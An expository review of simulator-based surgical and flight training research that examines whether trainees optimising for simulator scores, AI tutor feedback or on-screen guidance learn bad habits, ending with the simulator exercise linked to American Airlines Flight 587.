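In *Assessment of technical skills based on learning curve analyses* (2021), Hardon, van Gastel and colleagues also measured how hard trainees pressed and pulled. They gave 24 first-year surgical residents in the Netherlands a box trainer to take home for three weeks. The trainer displayed the time, the path length and the number of times the resident had exceeded a force limit after each run. To finish a task, residents had to match the average results of seven experienced surgeons. The researchers analysed 4,268 runs and excluded another 278 that residents had abandoned because of interruptions.

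All the residents reached the required level. On average across the tasks, time fell by 61%, path length by 50% and the force measures by 32%, so the residents didn't have to get rougher to get faster. But force improved in jumps, with setbacks in between, and this pattern was unrelated to the smooth improvement in time and path length. A trainer who saw only time and path length could not have told which residents were handling the material gently. Hardon and colleagues couldn't determine whether the force penalties made the residents gentler, because every resident saw them.

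### Telling trainees to be careful

A simpler remedy is to tell trainees that caution matters more than speed. Paul, Glathe and colleagues (2021), in *Mental rotation ability predicts the acquisition of basic endovascular skills*, did this with 19 medical students who spent three days learning to guide a catheter through simulated arteries to the neck. An instructor gave them feedback, starting with their most serious errors, and asked them to treat the simulator as a real patient.

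The researchers gave each student a combined score for number of errors and time taken, and this score improved steadily. A cardiologist who had not seen the scores also rated recordings of the tests. He saw clear improvement in the easier step, placing a catheter in the large artery above the heart, and by the third day he gave 95% of those attempts full marks. His ratings of the harder step, steering a catheter into the neck artery, did not improve significantly, and on the last day he still rated 17% of the attempts unacceptable. Two students had pushed the catheter forward quickly and without control, with no guidewire leading it, which can injure a real artery.

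The measured score rose, but an expert's ratings of the harder step stayed flat. A score that counts errors can therefore also miss important parts of performance, because these error counts mostly covered basic handling. But only one expert rated the work, and the students worked with more difficult anatomy each day, so they may have improved even though their ratings did not.

The students' motives are also unclear. They knew which metrics the researchers would record, and they had to complete the procedure as often as possible in each 20-minute test, which somewhat undercuts the advice to put caution first. Paul and colleagues think that the students had not fully grasped how the catheter and guidewire work together. This is a simpler explanation for those two reckless pushes than score exploitation, and nothing in the study contradicts it.

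Trainees' own accounts could show whether anyone does this on purpose. The surgical trainees whom Siddharth and colleagues interviewed liked having target scores, preferred them to a fixed number of repetitions, and liked the idea of a leader board. One trainee proposed requiring both a number of hours and a minimum score, saying that people don't use simulators without an incentive. Another had practised suturing repeatedly on a simulator before moving to a job that required it, and then had no problems doing it in the operating theatre.

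None of the trainees quoted describes making a careless or pointless move to gain points, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Only seven people gave interviews, eight months after the programme, and the researchers asked what made trainees use the simulator, not how they got their scores. Trainees might also hesitate to admit such moves to senior colleagues who run simulator training. Working hard on a simulator often has the intended effect, as in the suturing story.

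### Practising with and without an instructor

If trainees develop bad habits by practising for a simulator's score, an instructor should notice and correct them. Snyder, Vandromme and colleagues (2009), at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, tested this in *Proficiency-Based Laparoscopic and Endoscopic Training With Virtual Reality Simulators*. They randomly assigned 36 medical students to practise keyhole surgery and endoscopy either alone or with an instructor. Both groups trained until they reached expert level on the simulators, which took a median of 11 hours.

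The students who trained alone needed fewer hours to reach expert level. The hazard ratio was 2.62, so at any point in practice, a student training alone who had not yet reached expert level was about 2.6 times as likely to reach it in the next short stretch as a comparable student with an instructor. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 6.85. Both groups needed about the same number of repetitions, so the students with instructors seem to have spent longer on each one, perhaps because they stopped to talk. If those conversations taught them to work more safely, the extra time was worthwhile, but hours to proficiency do not measure safety.

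The follow-up is more informative because it involved live animals. In *Effects of Virtual Reality Simulator Training Method and Observational Learning on Surgical Performance*, Snyder, Vandromme and colleagues (2011) had 32 students perform a series of tasks on pigs after they had reached expert level on the simulators. The students who had trained alone completed the tasks slightly sooner, with a hazard ratio of 1.28, but the difference was not significant (95% interval 0.96 to 1.72). The interval allows for at most a tiny advantage from having an instructor. The trial could detect a moderate effect, since students who had watched the real procedure beforehand did better than those who had seen only a video (1.47, interval 1.09 to 1.98).

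The students who trained alone had every opportunity to learn habits that only raised their simulator scores, but they performed the procedure on the pigs at least as quickly as the others. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the worry, in which people who practise alone for a score learn to do well on the simulator and then struggle in a real body.

These results don't rule out a weaker version of the claim, for two reasons. First, the main outcome was time to successful completion, so a student who tears some tissue and finishes in 10 minutes can look better on that measure than one who takes 12 minutes and tears nothing. Second, both groups trained towards the same simulator benchmarks. If those benchmarks taught bad habits, both groups could have learned them, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

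The benchmarks at least covered more than speed. Snyder, Vandromme and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of Colonoscopy Skills after Virtual Reality Simulator Training*, retested 13 of the students on a simulated bowel examination after a median of four and a half months without practice. Their median score had risen from 5 to 10 out of 10 during training and was still 10 at the retest. Students who fell short of the expert standard had usually pumped too much air into the bowel or used too much force. The researchers suggest that people may keep their speed longer than their ability to avoid errors. If so, a trainee who returns after a few months could be fast and rough without ever having tried to exploit a score. This is only a plausible idea, because the study retested just 13 people, five of whom had trained alone. It could have detected only a very large difference between the two ways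 of training.

In a newer trial that could have filled the gap, *Does supervision matter?*, Gkekas, Edblom and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 Swedish medical students to practise threading a cord through eight loops, either alone or with an instructor guiding them over a video link. The simulator recorded path length, angular movement and errors, but a storage malfunction erased the data. Only the completion times survived, because the researchers had video recordings.

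On the first test after 20 minutes of practice, the supervised students took 168 seconds on average and the others took 213. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the supervised students being 108 seconds faster to their being 18 seconds slower, so the trial is compatible with either a large benefit from supervision or none. Gkekas and colleagues had calculated that they needed 36 students for even a 70% chance of detecting the effect they expected. They still describe their results as preliminary evidence that supervision is superior, which is a stronger claim than the times support.

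The supervised students rated their feedback much more highly than those who had only the simulator (4.6 against 2.6). This matters for motivation, and trainees who see little value in a simulator's feedback may pay less attention to its warnings. But the ratings don't show that either group handled the instruments more safely.

### Training that counts errors

The psychologist Anthony Gallagher has championed *proficiency-based progression*, a training method that focuses on errors. Experts agree on a list of specific mistakes that an observer can see and count, such as burning tissue that the surgeon should have left alone. Trainees practise until they make as few of these mistakes as experienced surgeons do, and only then move on. Time may still be part of the score, but a fast run with too many errors fails. The error limit works like the minimum safety scores described earlier, except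 that trainees practise towards it from the start.

Gkekas and colleagues cite two trials, both co-written by Gallagher, of training surgeons on a simulator to a set standard before they removed real gallbladders. In the first, from 2002, Seymour and colleagues found that residents who had trained in virtual reality performed significantly better than those who had not. *Towards best practice in developing motor skills* adds that the simulator-trained learners progressed 29% faster and were significantly less likely to fail at dissecting the gallbladder, so the training made them faster without making their work worse. In the second, from 2007, Ahlberg and colleagues found that residents who had trained to a proficiency standard made significantly fewer errors during their first ten operations.

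Smaller pieces of evidence on how trainees handle tissue mostly agree. In *Laparoscopic simulation training with proficiency targets improves practice and performance* (2010), interns who received targets and progress reports were rated about 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations higher for tissue handling, efficiency and overall competence. In *Effect of a structured virtual reality simulation curriculum on laparoscopic performance*, 19 surgical trainees who had taken a simulator course handled tissue better in a pig gallbladder operation than 52 who had not. *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance* found no significant difference in tissue handling when 12 urologists, half of them simulator-trained, removed kidneys from pigs. If aiming for simulator targets generally made people rough, at least one of these comparisons should have found worse tissue handling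 in the group trained that way.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have also found benefits from simulator training in general. *Towards best practice in developing motor skills* cites one from 2011, which found that teaching medical skills by simulation worked better than traditional clinical education. Another, from 2020, found that virtual reality training improved efficiency and overall performance in keyhole surgery on joints.

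None of this isolates the effect of counting errors. The trainees in the two gallbladder trials had practised on a simulator and the comparison groups had not had the same training, so the benefit could have come from the practice, regardless of what the simulator scored. A fair test would give two groups the same simulator and hours of practice, score one on errors and the other on time, and then compare the injuries they cause in a real operation. Stefanidis and colleagues came close to that experiment, but they required error-free suturing from everyone, including the group training for speed.

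## A brain surgery simulator that taught four measurements

The trials of speed and motion goals each recorded only a few measures, so they could easily have missed a side effect. The NeuroVR, a simulator used by researchers at McGill University in Montreal, records 54 variables 50 times a second while a trainee removes a tumour from a virtual brain. The trainee removes tissue with an aspirator in the dominant hand, and lifts tissue and seals bleeding vessels with forceps in the other. The aim is to take out the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy brain as possible. The researchers taught students four metrics and later checked whether the others had changed.

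### How the tutor chose its lessons

Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (2020) describe the teaching software in *The Virtual Operative Assistant*. They started with recordings of 28 skilled operators (neurosurgeons, fellows and senior residents) and 22 novices (junior residents and medical students), and computed 270 metrics for each person. A search procedure then added and removed metrics to find the set that best separated the two groups, and selected four.

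| Metric | Teaching step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum force applied with the forceps | 1. Safety | −0.60 |
| Bleeding rate | 1. Safety | −0.51 |
| Average distance between the two instrument tips | 2. Movement | −1.49 |
| Average acceleration of the forceps | 2. Movement | −0.27 |

The classifier, a linear support vector machine, expresses each metric in standard deviations from the average of all 50 people. It multiplies each by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant. A positive total means "skilled". All four weights are negative, so a trainee raises the total by pressing less hard, causing less bleeding, keeping the instruments closer together and moving the forceps more gently.

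The classifier labelled 46 of the 50 people correctly and mistook four novices for skilled operators. This is another expert-novice comparison, with the weaknesses already described. The accuracy is probably too high because the researchers chose the metrics using the same people.

The total also lets good scores on some metrics make up for bad scores on others. A trainee who presses one standard deviation harder than average and causes bleeding one standard deviation faster loses 1.11 points, but gains 1.49 by holding the tips one standard deviation closer together. Mirchi and colleagues saw this problem and didn't use the total to decide who could move on. They asked experienced neurosurgeons what to teach first, and the surgeons chose safety, although tip distance had by far the largest weight. Trainees therefore had to reach the target on both safety metrics before the software taught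 them the movement metrics. The target was the average of all 50 people, including novices, which is a fairly lenient standard for "skilled".

After each operation, the trainee sees which metrics fell short, gets spoken and written advice, and can watch a video of a skilled surgeon. Mirchi and colleagues worried that such a system might only show users how to "cheat" the algorithm and "give the illusion of being skilled". They wanted experts to check the results and researchers to test whether the skill carried over to real operations.

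### The original trial

Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, randomly assigned 70 medical students to three groups. One group learned from the AI tutor, another from senior residents who watched remotely, and the third got no feedback. Each student did five practice operations of five minutes each, then a 13-minute operation on a more realistic tumour. The residents did not know which metrics the tutor taught.

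A second AI system, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), scored everyone from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). All three groups started close to −0.6. By the last practice operation, the tutored students averaged 0.14, the students taught by residents −0.62 and the students without feedback −0.56. The tutored students finished far ahead, but the 16 metrics behind the score included the four that the tutor taught.

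Experts who did not know which group each student was in also rated videos of the realistic operation on a seven-point scale. The tutored students averaged 4.63, the residents' students 4.40 and the controls 3.86, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The residents had taught to all six categories that the experts rated. The tutored students therefore did about as well as the residents' students on the test that resembled the residents' lessons, after scoring much higher on the one that resembled their own.

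All 23 tutored students passed the safety step, but only 14 completed the movement step. Passing the safety step didn't guarantee that a student operated more safely than the controls. Bleeding rate, one of the two safety metrics, varied so much between students that the groups did not clearly differ on it.

### What happened to the untaught metrics

In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (2023), Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues reanalyzed the practice operations of the 23 tutored students and the 23 controls. Their benchmark was 14 neurosurgeons who had performed the same virtual operation five times without feedback. They compared each student's first and fifth attempts on 180 metrics, after excluding 90 that covered suctioning blood.

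On average, the tutored students reached the neurosurgeons' range on the metrics they were taught. Of the 180 metrics, 62 changed significantly in this group. Ten of those also changed in the control group, leaving 52 untaught metrics that changed only in the tutored group.

The table compares the two groups of students on their fifth attempt. It gives each difference as a percentage of the neurosurgeons' average, calculated from the published figures.

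| Untaught metric | Tutored students compared with controls | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of healthy tissue removal | Lower | 76% |
| Speed of the dominant hand | Lower | 48% |
| Acceleration of the dominant hand | Lower | 35% |
| Rate of tumour removal | Lower | 32% |

The tutored students' damage to healthy tissue fell within the neurosurgeons' range, but they moved their dominant hands and removed tumour more slowly than the neurosurgeons did. The students had become safer and slower, whereas the usual worry about simulator scores is that trainees will become faster and rougher.

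The controls got faster and rougher. Between their first and fifth attempts, they increased the rate at which they removed tumour, but the rate at which they removed healthy brain rose by about one and a half times as much. They had no score to improve, only a tumour to remove within a five-minute limit. If the researchers had seen this change on an ordinary simulator with a visible score, they might easily have blamed the score.

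Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that the tutored students slowed down because training the non-dominant hand may alter how the brain controls the other one. A simpler explanation is that a student who must keep two instruments close together, and move one of them gently, will probably slow down both. The tutor also gave its advice only after each attempt. Its advice on force and acceleration was always to reduce them, and it did not identify the moments when a quick movement would have been fine. The students seem to have overshot in one respect, because the force they applied with the forceps ended up changing less abruptly than the neurosurgeons' did. All of this is inference, since nobody reports asking the students what they were trying to do.

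Under any of these explanations, the side effects depend on which metrics the tutor teaches. If the search had picked the rate of tumour removal, the students might have sped up and damaged more brain tissue. The safety-first rule may have helped prevent that, but the trial can't isolate its effect because no group learned the movement metrics first.

Slowness may not be a fault in a beginner, either. Neurosurgeons can move quickly because they know where the tumour ends, and a student who copied their speed without that knowledge would be dangerous. Slowness would matter more if it lasted, but each student performed only a handful of short operations in training, so the study cannot show whether the tutored students would have become faster with more practice.

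### How many of the changes were real

With 180 metrics tested at the 5% level, about nine (180 × 0.05) would look significant by chance in a group where nothing had changed. Fazlollahi and colleagues did not correct for this because they didn't want to miss real effects. Chance could explain several of the 62 changes, but it can't plausibly explain all of them.

The simulator's metrics overlap heavily, so the 62 changes are not separate side effects. A student who slows one hand will change that hand's average speed and acceleration, and probably several other measures, both during tumour removal and over the whole operation. A few real changes in behaviour could account for most of the 62.

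The controls' 10 changes can't be compared with the nine expected by chance, because the 10 include only metrics that also changed in the tutored group. The controls' full total must be at least 11, since their rate of tumour removal rose significantly and the tutored group's did not.

The figure of 52 is also a problem because it counts metrics that changed significantly at the 5% level in the tutored group but not in the controls. A metric with a p-value of 0.04 in the tutored group and 0.06 in the controls would count, even though the two groups had behaved almost identically. The definition also excludes two of the study's most striking results. Healthy-tissue damage changed significantly in both groups, in opposite directions, and tumour removal changed significantly only in the controls.

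Comparing the two groups directly at the end of training is a better test. The Bonferroni correction, a strict way to allow for 180 comparisons, divides the 5% threshold by 180, which gives about 0.03%. Based on p-values reconstructed from the published confidence intervals, the differences in hand speed and tumour removal meet this threshold, but the difference in healthy-tissue damage, at roughly 0.09%, does not. The evidence that the tutored students ended up slower than the controls is therefore a little stronger than the evidence that they damaged less healthy tissue. The correction is especially strict for healthy-tissue damage, though, because any surgeon would have chosen that metric in advance.

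### Why experts still saw economical movement

Experts in the 2022 trial rated the tutored students 1.35 points higher than the controls for economy of movement (95% interval 0.39 to 2.31). The higher rating seems odd because the tutored students moved slowly and removed less tumour per minute. Fazlollahi and colleagues think the result shows a limit of judging expertise one metric at a time, because the metrics interact to produce what an observer sees.

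Economy of movement also depends on how far the instruments travel rather than how fast, and a rater watching a video may well notice wasted movements before the pace. The experts rated the final, realistic operation, whereas the 2023 analysis covered the practice operations. The students had 13 minutes for the realistic tumour instead of five and may have worked differently.

The ratings do support the finding on safety. The experts scored the tutored students 1.17 points higher than the controls on respect for tissue, and the residents' students 0.85 points higher than the controls. The experts did not use the simulator's metrics, so this is some of the best evidence that the tutored students had learned more than how to score well on those metrics, although the ratings still came from a virtual operation on the same simulator.

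### Adding human instructors

McGill Reporter's *Assessing unintended consequences in AI-based neurosurgical training* concluded that human instruction is still necessary to detect and compensate for such changes. That is plausible, but the 2023 analysis left out the students the residents had taught. A human teaching the same four metrics might have slowed the students just as much.

The McGill team's later trials used ICEMS to teach trainees as well as score them. It checks performance five times a second and gives spoken feedback during the operation when a metric stays more than one standard deviation from the expert benchmark for over a second. According to McGill University's *AI-guided feedback outperforms human instructors in neurosurgical training study*, a trial with 97 trainees compared ICEMS tutoring, in-person expert instruction and no real-time feedback, and the trainees tutored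 by ICEMS did best.

Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) then combined the two in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*. They randomly assigned 88 medical students to three kinds of feedback and analysed the results of 87. ICEMS detected the errors in every group. One group heard the software give advice, another heard a resident read out the same words, and the third heard a resident give the advice in his own words.

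In the final operation, on a realistic tumour, the third group averaged −0.14 on the ICEMS scale, compared with −0.35 for the group taught by the software's voice and −0.32 for the group taught by the scripted resident. Personal advice seems to have helped, although all three averages were on the novice side of zero. The groups had not clearly differed on the last practice operation, which they did without feedback. One resident also taught everyone in the third group, so he may just have been a good teacher. The same system both decided when to correct the students and scored them, an overlap that also made the 2022 trial hard to interpret.

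Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues (2025) examined individual metrics from the same trial in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*. The 28 students with personal advice triggered 728 corrections, or 26 each. The 30 who heard the software triggered 1,464, or about 49 each. By the third practice operation, the students with personal advice were also removing healthy tissue at a lower rate. On the realistic tumour, they used less force with the aspirator, but the two groups did not clearly differ on the other four metrics.

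Davidovic and colleagues could have tested whether a human instructor prevents the slowing seen in 2023, but they did not report hand speed or the rate of tumour removal. The newer tutor's design fixes part of the problem because it warns trainees when they use too little force with the forceps as well as too much, but its other instructions are still to reduce something.

Two meta-analyses from 2026 report less favorable results for AI tutoring in general. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* pooled three trials with 281 participants and found no significant difference in technical performance between real-time AI coaching and human experts. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* found that AI tutoring raised expert ratings by 0.20 points, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.39, but rated the evidence as low-certainty.

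In at least one trial, the team has also moved away from teaching safety first. Students start with the distance between the instrument tips, then unlock three force metrics one at a time, according to TrialX's *Effect of Intelligent Tutor Induced Pausing on Learning Simulated Surgical Skills*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The tutor gives no feedback on bleeding or damage to healthy tissue. The trial compares ways of pausing after an error, and every group follows the same order, so the results won't show what difference the order makes.

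All these students operated on virtual tissue. In a McGill thesis, Uthamacumaran (2026) adapted the scoring system to real calf brains, using operations by 47 people who ranged from novices to neurosurgeons, and evaluated how well different AI models score expertise on that tissue. This is a step towards finding out whether teaching from those scores makes surgery safer.

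## Dependence on on-screen help and familiar cases

ICEMS, the newer McGill tutor, warns students during the simulated operation when they press too hard. Surgeons operating on patients rarely get such warnings, so a student who waits for them could do well on the simulator without learning to judge force. A student who practises on only one virtual patient could similarly do well by memorising that case. Even if neither student is trying to exploit the score and the metrics are sensible, the scores would be misleading because they partly reflect the simulator's warnings or the student's familiarity with the case.

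### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed research on feedback in learning movements and proposed what psychologists now call the *guidance hypothesis*. Feedback steers a learner towards the correct movement, so it improves performance during practice, but constant feedback can weaken performance once the feedback stops. The usual explanation is that learners who are told about every error have little reason to notice errors by sight or feel.

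Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite explain in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that, under the hypothesis, feedback helps people who use it to reduce their errors and harms people who rely on it. The harm should be greater when the feedback is frequent or controls the movement heavily. They tested this by combining two forms of feedback with two frequencies, and concluded that the results supported the hypothesis.

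If the hypothesis is right, a rising score during practice with on-screen help is weak evidence of what a trainee has learned, so learning has to be measured with the help turned off.

### Extra guidance in landing practice

In *Transfer and quasi-transfer effects of scene detail and visual augmentation* (1997), Lintern, Taylor and colleagues taught beginning flight students to land in a simulator and then followed their progress in a real aeroplane. They varied the number of practice landings, the amount of detail in the simulated view, and whether the display added visual guidance that a pilot wouldn't see through a real windscreen. A control group trained in the simulator with no outside view.

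Guidance improved later performance in the aeroplane for students who had trained with a low-detail view, but worsened it for those who had trained with a moderately detailed one. A simple version of the guidance hypothesis predicts harm in both cases. The result shows that the effect of the same help can depend on what else the trainee can see. Perhaps the low-detail view gave beginners so few cues that the guidance taught them what a good approach looked like, while the moderately detailed view already contained useful cues and the guidance drew attention away from them.

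*Simulator Scene Detail and Visual Augmentation Guidance in Landing Training* (Taylor, Lintern and colleagues, 1991), an earlier paper on an experiment with the same design, shows why the aeroplane test mattered. In a simulator test, students who had trained with guidance did better, and so did those who had trained with moderate scene detail. In the aeroplane, however, the low-detail group needed fewer landing sessions than the moderate-detail group.

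The control group also did better on this measure than the moderate-detail group, which had practised landings with the more detailed view. The control group had practised no landings and had spent the same time on an instrument pattern (a set course flown by the instruments). This result comes close to negative transfer, but the control group's practice may have helped them, since Lintern and colleagues found that simulator training without a view also builds skills that help in the aeroplane.

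One compromise is to show the guidance only when a student strays from the correct path. A student who flies well then sees an ordinary view and has to learn from it. Under the guidance hypothesis, this should reduce dependence, but it might not remove it, because a student could fly loosely and rely on the guidance to warn of errors. Comparing guidance with no guidance can't show whether the compromise works. ICEMS already works this way, but it decided when to correct students in all three groups of the trial by Giglio and colleagues, so that trial can't show it either.

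### Highlighting the bone to drill

The clearest evidence on withdrawing help comes from ear surgery. In a mastoidectomy, the surgeon drills away bone behind the ear to reach the middle ear, while avoiding the facial nerve and the inner ear. Students in Copenhagen practise this on the Visible Ear Simulator, a laptop program with a handheld device that pushes back as they drill. At each step, its built-in tutor highlights in green the bone the student should remove. Andersen (2023), in *Simulation-based training and assessment of mastoidectomy*, calls this green-lighting and contrasts it with text and pictures, which students must interpret before acting on them.

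Steven Andersen and colleagues first withdrew the on-screen tutor in *Learning Curves of Virtual Mastoidectomy in Distributed and Massed Practice* (2015). Forty medical students each completed 12 virtual operations, with some randomly assigned to have the tutor for the first five. Two senior ear surgeons, who didn't know which student had done what, scored the drilled bones on a 26-point checklist. The tutored students averaged 14.6 points over those five operations and the others 13.4. When the tutor was switched off, the tutored students' scores dropped, and Andersen reports that they needed several more operations to catch up with students who had never had it.

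The drop was smaller among students who spread their practice over several weeks than among those who did all 12 operations in one day. Andersen and colleagues think spacing reduced the drop by giving the skills time to settle. It might have, but the researchers recruited the two groups about six months apart and did not randomly assign students to a schedule.

They then tried switching the tutor on only for every third operation, hoping that students would benefit without becoming dependent on it. In *The Effect of Simulator-Integrated Tutoring for Guidance in Virtual Reality Simulation Training* (Andersen, Mikkelsen and Sørensen, 2020), 16 students trained this way and 14 never had the tutor. Both groups could read step-by-step instructions. The tutor raised scores by 3.8 points while it was on. In operations without it, the tutored group scored 1.4 points lower than the other group.

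Part of that deficit arose because the tutored students often removed too little bone, and the raters could not give credit for leaving a nerve or membrane unharmed if it was still buried. Their technique may therefore have been no more dangerous than the other group's. But knowing how much bone to remove is part of the operation, and the green colouring had been showing them that. The researchers also had not randomly assigned students to the two groups, so the groups may have differed from the start.

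The tutored group's automatic simulator score was 3.6 percentage points higher, even though surgeons rated the other group higher on operations without the tutor. The automatic score mainly reflects how efficiently a trainee drills. Andersen found that it correlated only weakly with the surgeons' ratings (0.30) and that trainees could appear more efficient by drilling too little, so the researchers required them to remove a minimum amount of bone to pass. The score also excluded some serious errors, such as injuring critical structures. In operations without the tutor, the previously tutored students hit the inner ear and one of the small hearing bones less often, but hit the eardrum and the skin of the ear canal more often.

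Andersen and colleagues suggest that students stop thinking when the tutor is on, but an earlier measurement, from the 2015 experiment, doesn't fit this very well. While students drilled, the simulator occasionally showed a letter and timed how quickly they pressed the matching key. A student who was drilling the green area without thinking should have had attention to spare and reacted faster, but tutoring made no apparent difference to reaction times. Reaction time is a crude measure, however, and can't show what people are thinking about.

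Feedback after the operation seems to work better. In a later experiment that Andersen describes, students who saw a summary of their metrics during a spaced training programme improved on both the surgeons' checklist and the automatic score. They kept these gains two to three months later. A summary can't guide the drill, so students have to remember it and apply it themselves next time.

### Practising on one bone or many

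Trainees who always see the same case could learn where its nerve runs instead of how to find a nerve. Airline crews who know which emergency is coming have a similar advantage.

In *The effect of anatomical variation on learning and cognitive load*, Frendø, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 medical students. Each student performed 12 virtual mastoidectomies over four blocks of training. Half drilled the same bone every time, and the other half got a different case each time. Both groups then operated on two anatomies that were new to them, and two raters scored the results without knowing which group each student was in.

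The students who had practised on varied bones improved by 7.9 points, from 9.9 to about 17.8 out of 26, and those who had practised on one bone improved by 6.3, from 10.7 to about 17.0. As percentages, the gains were 80% and 59%, partly because the varied group started from a lower score. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.52). Arnesen, Frithioff and colleagues (2022) had already reported in *Mastoidectomy Training*, from the same trial, that the groups also performed similarly about three weeks later, and on a 3D-printed bone.

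The performance of students who had practised on only one bone did not collapse when they met a new one. But the trial is too small to show that repetition does no harm. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference in improvement of anywhere from about 1.5 points in favour of the single bone to 4.7 in favour of variety. The variety was also limited. The simulator has seven bones, each in a left and a right version, so some of the "different" cases must have been mirror images, and all were within the normal range. Frendø and colleagues suspect that the beginners knew too little anatomy to notice the differences. Experienced trainees might be more likely to exploit a familiar case, or to benefit from an unfamiliar one.

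Another trial from the same hospital had a less clear result. Omari, Frithioff and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Case Variation on Mastoidectomy Training Using 3D‐Printed Temporal Bones Models*, had 24 students drill ten plastic bones with real surgical drills. Half got identical copies, and half got a mix of five anatomies. All but one returned three months later to drill two more. The later scores below are calculated from the published changes.

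| Score out of 25 | Identical bones | Varied bones |
|---|---|---|
| Last training operation | 18.2 | 20.6 |
| Three months later, on the bone the identical group had practised | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| Three months later, on a bone new to everyone | 18.3 | 16.9 |

The same group scored almost equally well on the bone they had practised on and the new one. If they had memorised the practised bone, they should have done much better on it, so this is good evidence against memorisation, at least in beginners.

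Omari and colleagues conclude that novices should start with identical models because varied ones harm retention. The steep decline is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the two groups' last training operations were on different bones, and the varied group's score of 20.6 may partly reflect an easier bone. The groups were only 1.4 points apart on the new bone, which is the fairest comparison in the table.

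The researchers also removed the step-by-step manual and the finished example bone for the later tests. Students who faced a new anatomy each time may have relied on these aids more than students who had drilled the same bone ten times. If so, some of the apparent forgetting was dependence on the aids. The trial can't separate the two because the tests without aids also came three months later.

### Telling dependence from incomplete learning

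A drop in score after help ends does not prove dependence. Suppose a student scores 18 with green-lighting and 14 without it. The four-point difference shows that the highlighting was useful, but measuring its effect on learning requires a second student who has practised just as often without it. If that student also scores 14, the tutored student has not finished learning. If the untutored student scores 16, relying on the tutor lowered the tutored student's score by two points, and if the untutored student scores 12, the tutor taught something that lasted. Studies of people who learn with AI help and then lose it need the same comparison.

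By this standard, the 3.8 points in the green-lighting study are not evidence of dependence, but the 1.4-point deficit is. That deficit may still mean only that tutored students had less practice deciding for themselves where to drill. The 2015 students caught up after several operations without help, which suggests delayed learning more than a lasting bad habit.

Tests on unseen cases also need a comparison group, because a new case may just be harder. Gawęcki, Węgrzyniak and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Virtual Reality Training on the Quality of Real Antromastoidectomy*, trained ten doctors on the same virtual bone for five sessions. The doctors' average rating rose from 1.84 to 4.27 out of 5, and their total number of mistakes fell from 11 to none. When they then performed part of the operation on patients under supervision, their average rating fell to 3.57, and five of the ten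 did not finish. Two lacked the confidence to go on, two ran out of time, and the supervisor stopped one because continuing might have been dangerous.

This doesn't establish that the doctors had learned a single bone by heart, because they had also moved from a screen to a living patient, and no other group had trained on varied bones or gone without simulator training. Those who did best in the last simulation also tended to do best in surgery (a correlation of 0.89), so the simulator score probably reflected some real skill, although the same two supervisors rated both and may have carried over their impressions of each doctor. Moving to a harder setting can lower scores even without a patient. In *Novices perform better in virtual reality simulation than in traditional cadaveric dissection*, Andersen, Cayé-Thomasen and Sørensen compared residents' work in the simulator with their work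 on donated bones. They named both the built-in tutor and the simpler virtual task as possible reasons for the higher simulator scores.

The kind of error can help to separate these explanations. Students who leave too much bone in place once the green colouring is gone may have relied on it to know when to stop. But beginners also make this error for other reasons. Andersen, Konge and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the plateau of novices in virtual reality simulation training of mastoidectomy*, found that 40 novices judged their own performance poorly and often quit before their time was up, because they didn't know when to stop or how to improve. Stopping too soon is therefore a sign of dependence only if it is more common among students who used the tutor than among equally practised students who did not.

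## Flight 587 and a simulator that delayed the pilot's controls

A simulator that responds unlike the real machine can also teach bad habits. US investigators examined a suspected case after American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York on November 12, 2001, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The airline had trained the first officer, who was flying the plane, with a simulator exercise that secretly disabled the flight controls for up to ten seconds.

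### The accident

A pilot normally rolls an airliner by turning the control wheel, which moves the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. Foot pedals move the rudder, a hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Airline pilots seldom use much rudder except to line up with the runway in a crosswind or keep straight after an engine fails, and they mostly do so at low speed.

According to *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, the Airbus A300-600 took off about 100 seconds after a Boeing 747. It met the 747's wake turbulence, the swirling air behind a large aircraft, twice within 15 seconds. The first time, the first officer turned the wheel rapidly back and forth but hardly touched the pedals. The second time, the aircraft was already banked 23° left in a turn, and the wake would have rolled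 it about 10° further. He turned the wheel sharply right and pushed the right pedal, then pushed the left and right pedals alternately to their limits for about six seconds.

These reversals made the aircraft fly increasingly sideways. The force on the fin reached about twice the limit load, the greatest load that engineers expect in service. The fin was required to withstand only 1.5 times that load, and it broke off. If the first officer had stopped using the pedals at any moment before the fin broke off, the aircraft would have straightened itself.

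The first officer probably didn't realise that his own pedal inputs were causing the motion. After the fin had broken off, he said they were "stuck in it", and the captain told him to get out of it. The NTSB thinks both men blamed the wake.

### How the exercise worked

American began developing its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program (AAMP) in 1996, after a review of a decade of accidents to large airliners found that loss of control was the leading cause. The year before, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had suggested that airlines let pilots practise recovering from extreme positions, such as a bank of more than 90°, with the wings past vertical. One AAMP exercise produced such a bank in four steps:

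1. The instructor told the pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet and gave the usual wake turbulence warning.
2. The instructor pressed a button, and the simulator rolled the aircraft about 10° one way and then much further the other way.
3. The ailerons, spoilers and rudder had no effect until the bank reached 50° or ten seconds had passed.
4. Control returned gradually over 1.3 seconds, by which time the aircraft was rolling so fast that it was meant to pass 90° anyway.

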